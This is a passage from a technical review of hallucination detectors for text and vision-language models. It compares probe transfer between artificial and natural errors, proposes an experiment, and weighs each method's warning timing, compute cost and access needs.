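The most direct comparison of detectors also comes from research on text models. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the internal states of Llama-2-13B in three tasks: summarizing news, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of its features. In each task, the output can be checked against the source text, much as a caption can be checked against an image.

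They trained some probes on hallucinations that the model produced in ordinary use and others on artificial ones, then tested both on ordinary hallucinations. The table gives each probe's F1 and the F1 of random guessing at the most favorable rate.

| Task | Trained on ordinary errors | Trained on artificial errors | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 75% | 66% | 43% |
| Conversation | 94% | 83% | 79% |
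| Restaurants | 90% | 71% | 71% |

An F1 of 83% is only slightly better than random guessing, which gets 79% on that task because 70% of the answers contain a hallucination. On restaurant data, the probe trained on artificial errors did no better than guessing. It was clearly useful only on news summaries, even though it had fewer training examples there than the alternative.

Transfer was often better in the opposite direction. Probes trained on ordinary errors had an F1 of 90% on artificial errors in conversation and 94% on those in restaurant descriptions, where flagging every answer would score 67%. But the F1 was only 17% on news summaries, which the researchers think may be due to differences in the instructions for annotators. A method like HalTrapper needs transfer in the harder direction, from provoked errors to ordinary ones.

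For the conversations and restaurants, CH-Wang and colleagues made artificial errors by keeping a response that a person had written and changing the facts it was supposed to reflect. If the facts no longer mention that Clowns is a pub, for example, the phrase "Clowns pub" becomes unsupported. The model only read these responses, and none of the artificial errors were outputs of a misled model. But reading instead of writing can't be the whole problem, because probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 detected the 13-billion-parameter version's errors about equally well. The type of error probably matters too.

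Simhi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared probes trained on wrong answers that Mistral had written on request with probes trained on the tested model's own errors. The probes trained on requested answers were worse in every comparison at detecting errors the model made despite knowing the correct answer. In the reported test of predicting such errors before the model answered, they did no better than chance.

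Probes transferred better when the model made both sets of errors under pressure. A probe trained on errors that followed three wrong answers also detected errors in the story about Bob. In layer 15, it was only about 5% less accurate on average than a probe trained on the story. Simhi and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of prompts. These results support provocation more than the other text experiments do, because the model produced all the errors itself, but they mostly show transfer from one kind of pressure to another.

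The probe worked across prompts even though a single model made errors on different questions under different prompts. The researchers measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of errors that two sets share divided by the number of distinct errors across both. If two models each make 100 errors and share 30, the similarity is 30/170, or 0.18. Between models, the similarity ranged from 0.1 to 0.36 on questions that both could answer.

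This suits Internal Grounding better than External Expansion, which needs the model to invent the same objects each time. External Expansion may work better for images than for factual questions, since Zheng and colleagues found that many invented objects recur across prompts.

Other text-only studies defend the use of artificial errors but don't settle whether they resemble natural ones. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports that detectors trained on artificial errors generalize to other generators, error patterns and tasks, but this doesn't show that they generalize to natural errors. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) accepts that artificial errors may not match natural ones, but argues that developers rarely have enough natural examples early in development. It expects its conclusions to generalize because some of its artificial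 errors are subtle enough to mimic natural ones. The restaurant results show why this assumption of similarity needs testing.

### How close the multimodal studies come

Several studies of vision-language models report that hallucination detectors transfer between models or datasets, which is different from transferring between induced and spontaneous hallucinations. *TruthPrInt* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal state just before it names an object, and describes features of hallucination that different models and datasets share. Shi and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA-1.5's errors, along with a mapping from the internal states of five other models to LLaVA's. The probe's average AUROC on those models was 91%. The mapping method from *TruthPrInt* reached only 52% on the one model they could apply it to. These results suggest that different models' hallucinations have something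 in common internally, but all the errors in Shi and colleagues' test came from unedited answers to the same kinds of question.

*HalLoc* trains and tests its detector on inserted errors. For objects in captions, the detector had an F1 of 68% when it used only the image and the text. Versions that also received the internal states of a vision-language model scored between 27% and 58%. The researchers suspect that these states become less reliable in long answers. The states may also carry less of a signal when a model reads someone else's error than when it makes its own. Shi and colleagues later trained the same detector on models' own answers, which shows that it can learn from them, but not whether a detector trained on inserted errors would work on them.

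A competition based on SHEEP tests the opposite direction, namely whether detectors built on models' errors also recognize invented ones. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams built detectors with training data that contained only model-written answers, while a third of the test answers were human-written. This direction was the easier one in two of the three text tasks.

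HalTrapper partly tests this resemblance, since it derives its scores from provoked text and applies them to ordinary captions. But Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with an equivalent detector built on spontaneous errors, and their suppression results are only indirect evidence. None of these multimodal studies trains one detector on a model's errors under misleading context and another on its ordinary errors, then compares the two on ordinary captions.

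### The missing experiment

The design that CH-Wang and colleagues used for text would work for images with a few changes:

1. One vision-language model captions several thousand photographs with an ordinary prompt, and annotators label every object as real or invented.
2. For other photographs, the same model continues finished captions after "There is also" and answers questions with false premises. Annotators label these objects by the same rules.
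3. The researchers train one detector on the ordinary captions and an identical one on the provoked text, with the same number of examples and the same share of hallucinations.
4. They test both on ordinary captions of photographs that neither detector has encountered.

The provoked text must include real objects as well as invented ones. If almost everything after "There is also" is invented, a detector can score well in training just by recognizing the phrase. It would then learn nothing that helps it detect hallucinations in captions without the phrase.

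Word position could make transfer look better than it is. Chen and colleagues showed that many internal detectors depend on where a word appears. Objects after "There is also" come at the end of the text, so a detector trained on them might learn only to flag late words, which would also catch many hallucinations in ordinary captions. Researchers testing transfer would therefore have to balance the positions of real and invented objects in both training sets, and compare the detectors with a baseline that uses only position, repetition and how common each object is.

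The result could be expressed as the share of the possible improvement that survives the change of training data:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{induced}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each *A* is an AUROC on ordinary captions. Suppose the baseline reaches 75%, the detector trained on ordinary errors 90%, and the one trained on induced errors 84%. Then *R* is 9/15, or 60%. A value near zero would mean that provoked errors teach the detector nothing useful beyond the baseline, even though an AUROC of 75% might look good by itself.

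A third detector, trained on errors that another model inserted, would show whether provoking hallucinations produces better training data. If it did as well as the detector trained on induced errors, researchers could use any plausible false text without misleading the model. They should also report results separately for errors that persist when a gray image replaces the photograph and for errors that disappear. If the detector trained on induced errors transferred well only to those that persist, that would suggest that misleading context reproduces the influence of language but not mistakes of perception.

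## How early does the warning come, and what does it cost?

A warning can arrive before the model writes anything, while it writes, after it has finished a draft, or after the user has the final answer. An earlier warning leaves more options. An application warned before the first word can decline the question or pass it to a stronger model, but one warned after the user has the final answer can only add a note or start again.

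HalTrapper lists suspected objects before the model writes its final caption, which Zheng and colleagues describe as early detection. By then, the model has already written a complete draft, continued it after "There is also" and described eight possible scenes outside the frame. An application that displays words as the model writes them would have to hide the draft or show text that it may soon replace.

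### Counting the passes

A model runs once for each token it writes, and one such run is called a forward pass. A 100-token caption therefore takes about 100 passes. Suppose that the continuation takes 5 tokens and each imagined scene takes 40. HalTrapper's total is then:

| Step | Passes |
|---|---|
| Draft caption | 100 |
| Continuation | 5 |
| Eight imagined scenes | 320 |
| Final caption, with two passes per token | 200 |
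| Total | 625 |

That is about six times the computation needed for an ordinary caption. It would be roughly five times with imagined scenes of 20 tokens and nine times with scenes of 80. This count excludes processing the image and prompts.

Internal Grounding needs much less computation than External Expansion. It adds only the five passes of the continuation, so a user who wants warnings but no rewritten caption needs about 5% more computation. External Expansion accounts for half of the total, yet adding it to Internal Grounding improved the captions only slightly in Zheng and colleagues' ablation.

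The eight imagination prompts do not depend on the draft, so they can run at the same time as it. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. They could also run first, in which case External Expansion would supply a list of suspect objects before the caption begins. HalTrapper does not do this, because it needs the draft for Internal Grounding and for choosing the random objects that fill its list.

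### One hint or many repeats

The warning from a misleading hint comes after the model has answered and requires one more question. Dang and colleagues propose the hint as an alternative that needs fewer queries than measuring consistency, which they say often takes 5 to 15 repeated answers. The number needed varies by question, so a tester cannot know in advance when to stop.

The hint is cheaper partly because it measures less. Repeated answers give a graded score, while a single hint shows only whether the answer changed once. Even the graded score is rough. If a model gives its favorite answer 65% of the time, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of

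$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points. One hinted answer gives no estimate at all of how often the same hint would succeed. Rewording the question without misleading the model also costs one question, and in the test by Ma and colleagues it was about as informative as a hint or more so.

### Before the first word

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, predict errors before the model has written anything. The model reads the image and the question in a single pass, and a probe then estimates the risk that the answer will contain a hallucination. The researchers trained separate probes on three kinds of internal representation:

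- the average output of the vision encoder, before the language model processes it;
- the language model's state at the last visual token;
- its state at the last token of the question.

Eight models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including AMBER, POPE and HaloQuest. GPT-4 then labeled each answer as a hallucination or not by comparing it with the reference answer. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 examples. The hallucination label is broader than usual because it also covers completely wrong answers to mathematical problems.

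The table gives the AUROC of each probe, with the two language-model states taken from the last layer.

| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4 | 59.6 | 93.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 68.3 | 68.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 | 66.8 | 91.5 |
| LLaVA | 61.1 | 62.7 | 90.3 |
| Phi-4-VL | 61.7 | 77.4 | 90.3 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 72.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 |
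| Llama-3.2-11B | 77.0 | 73.8 | 89.6 |
| FastVLM-7B | 68.3 | 70.3 | 61.4 |

The last question token is by far the best source for every model except FastVLM. For Molmo, a middle layer scored 93.7%, slightly better than the last layer. Running the probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, which the researchers estimate is less than 1% of the time needed to write a 100-token answer.

The probe for Molmo gives its warnings before the model begins to answer. At the threshold with the highest F1, it catches 80% of hallucinations, and 54% of its warnings are correct. Molmo hallucinated on about 13% of the questions, so per 1,000 questions the probe gives about 102 correct warnings and 86 false alarms, and misses about 25 hallucinations.

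These scores may not carry over to new data. Kogilathota and colleagues tested the probes on a random 20% of the same 10,000 questions. They describe no step to keep all questions about an image on the same side of the train-test split, although POPE, for example, asks six questions about each image. They also chose the thresholds using the test questions.

A probe can also score higher by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose two benchmarks have 500 questions each, with error rates of 5% and 40%. A detector that gives all questions in the first benchmark one score and all questions in the second a single higher score has an AUROC of 75%, even though it does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark.

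This could explain much of the first two probes' performance. The vision encoder never receives the question, and the visual tokens come before the question in the sequence, so neither representation can reflect what the user asked. Yet the vision-encoder probe reaches 79% for Qwen2.5-VL. It may be detecting pictures that are hard to interpret, or just telling diagrams from photographs.

The same shortcut is unlikely to explain all of the last question token's success. Its average AUROC was still about 86% within each of three subject areas: attributes, general visual understanding and reading text. But it fell to 69% on questions about knowledge and identity, and to 46% on questions about video and the order of events, where the models were wrong most often.

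An early warning also matters less when answers are short. Two thirds of the questions call for "yes" or "no", so a warning before the first word comes only one step before the complete answer. The model generates that word from the same internal state that the probe reads, so the model's probability for the word would be a natural baseline. Kogilathota and colleagues, however, compare their probes only with each other.

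An early warning would save more for captions, but HALP gives one score for the whole answer. It could flag a caption as risky without indicating which object in it to doubt, such as a chair or a lamp.

### While the model writes

The attention-based detectors that Chen and colleagues tested can score an object as soon as the model names it. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses signals from the model as it writes, but trains a classifier on them. Each attention head outputs a list of numbers that combines information from the tokens it attends to. VIB-Probe collects these outputs from every head in every layer (1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and compresses them into 256 numbers.

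To decide what to keep, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where *v* stands for the heads' outputs and *z* for the compressed version. The second term grows as *z* retains more information about *v*, so the probe has an incentive to discard whatever does not help it predict hallucinations. Removing this term lowered the AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5 from 82% to 72% on M-HalDetect, a collection of image descriptions in which experts marked the errors.

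For captions, VIB-Probe scores each sentence at its last token, so the warning comes after the false word but before the next sentence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was 96.5% on POPE, 83.0% on AMBER, 90.0% on M-HalDetect and 75.2% on captions of COCO images.

The caption result is the most relevant here because it is the only one of the four based on LLaVA-1.5's own errors. For POPE and AMBER, the researchers supplied both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. A model that correctly detects no dog in the picture may well react differently to a supplied "yes" than to a supplied "no", but that does not show that the probe would detect the error if the model itself wrongly identified a dog.

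After training on part of POPE, VIB-Probe lost less accuracy on the other benchmarks than a simpler probe of the last layer's state, whose accuracy dropped by 32% on M-HalDetect.

VIB-Probe can also correct a caption as the model writes it. When the risk for a token exceeds a threshold, it weakens the attention heads that contributed most to the warning and computes the token again. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 59.3% to 44.9%, a drop of 14 points. HalTrapper's drop under sampling was 10 points, although the images were probably different. VIB-Probe needs at most two passes per token, or 200 for a 100-token caption, plus a little computation for the probe. HalTrapper needs about 625 passes but, unlike VIB-Probe, no labeled captions for training.

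### Asking again without misleading

Repeated sampling warns last, after the model has answered the same question many times. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) measured how many answers it needs, using questions about medical images. The study collected equal numbers of answers to the original image and to slightly distorted versions of it. With one answer per set, semantic entropy on the original image was at chance, because there was no second answer to compare. A score that compares the two sets reached 59% to 75%, depending on the prompt and on how the software grouped the answers. Beyond 10 to 15 answers per set, all the scores improved by at most one or two points, so a full test takes 20 to 30 answers.

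*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) varies the question more systematically. It turns a yes/no question into a statement, such as "There is a cat in the image", and its negation. The model judges both as true or false, first with altered versions of the image and then with reworded versions of the statements. A classifier trained on labeled examples takes the pattern of agreement across the four combinations as input.

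The pattern can expose some errors that look stable. InstructBLIP often gave the same wrong answer for every rewording of the positive statement, but contradicted that answer when it judged the negated statement.

On AMBER, the method had an AUROC of 81.7% for Qwen2.5-VL with 10 model calls and 84.5% with 30. The best method based on plain repeated sampling reached 76.1% with about 10 calls. On another benchmark, PhD, a classifier trained on AMBER scored 67.8%, compared with 79.1% for one trained on PhD itself.

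An error that persists across all these variations still goes undetected. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude from experiments on text-only models that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness. Misleading hints likewise fail to expose an error that the model repeats despite them.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The methods' AUROCs aren't directly comparable because the methods score different things. HALP's best AUROC is about 93% and Internal Grounding's is 82%, but that doesn't show that HALP is the better detector. HALP predicts whether a whole answer will be wrong, VIB-Probe scores sentences in captions, and HalTrapper scores individual objects. A detector that is good at finding risky captions might still be unable to find the false word in them.

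The choice of task or model can change a score more than the choice of method does. VIB-Probe's results for the same model differ by 21 points between POPE and COCO captions. Gautam and colleagues' score, which compares clean and distorted images, had an AUROC of 88% for Qwen2.5-VL and 64% for Med-Gemma in one setting on endoscopy images. VIB-Probe's test on captions by LLaVA-1.5 is the closest match to HalTrapper, but VIB-Probe's 75.2% is for sentences and Internal Grounding's 82.3% is for objects.

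Precision is even harder to compare because the error rates differ too. If Molmo hallucinated on 5% of the questions instead of 13%, only about 30% of HALP's warnings would be correct, not 54%.

A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same captions from the same model. HALP and VIB-Probe would have to predict which captions or sentences contain an invented object. HalTrapper scores individual objects, so its scores would have to be combined into one per caption or sentence, for instance by taking the highest.

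### What each method needs

Most commercial models do not give users access to attention maps or activations, which rules out several methods whatever their accuracy.

| Method | When the warning comes | Access needed | Trained on labels? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALP | Before the first word | Activations | Yes | One small probe |
| Attention-based detectors | When an object appears | Attention weights | No | Almost none |
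| VIB-Probe | End of each sentence | Attention-head outputs | Yes | One small probe |
| Internal Grounding | After a draft | Attention maps | No | A short continuation |
| External Expansion | After a draft, or before it | Text | No | Eight imagined scenes |
| Misleading hint | After the answer | Text | No | One more answer |
| Ezzati and colleagues | After the answer | Text | Yes | 10 to 30 short answers |
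| Gautam and colleagues | After the answer | Text and token probabilities | No | 20 to 30 answers |

HalTrapper's correction step, contrastive decoding, needs more access to the model than its detectors do. It requires the model's scores for every possible next token and control over which token comes next. With a commercial model, a user could run External Expansion and read the warnings, but could not apply the correction.

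### When provocation is worth the cost

For someone with full access to a model, provocation has few advantages over methods that use less compute. Like provocation, attention-based detectors can point to specific objects without training, but they don't need the model to generate a continuation. Internal Grounding uses only slightly more compute than these detectors, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy, which requires testing both on the same captions.

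External Expansion is more clearly useful when only text access is available. It can name a likely false object without labeled training examples, whereas a hint or a repeated question tests one answer at a time. Its list depends only on the image, so a photo archive that describes each picture in several languages could run the eight prompts once per picture and check every caption against the same list. But Zheng and colleagues tested it only on open models, and it did poorly on MiniGPT-4.

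The paper does not compare External Expansion with the simpler method of asking the model directly about each object it mentioned. For a caption with six objects, this takes six one-word answers instead of about 320 tokens of imagined scenes. These answers can be wrong, because LLaVA-1.5 often accepts absent objects that are plausible in the scene. External Expansion would be worth the extra computation if it caught objects that the model wrongly confirms.

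Misleading hints are most useful for testing a model whose real users will mislead it too. For example, a medical student may ask about a scan and suggest the wrong diagnosis. If the model then abandons a correct answer, the tester has found a failure that matters whether or not it predicts errors on neutral questions.
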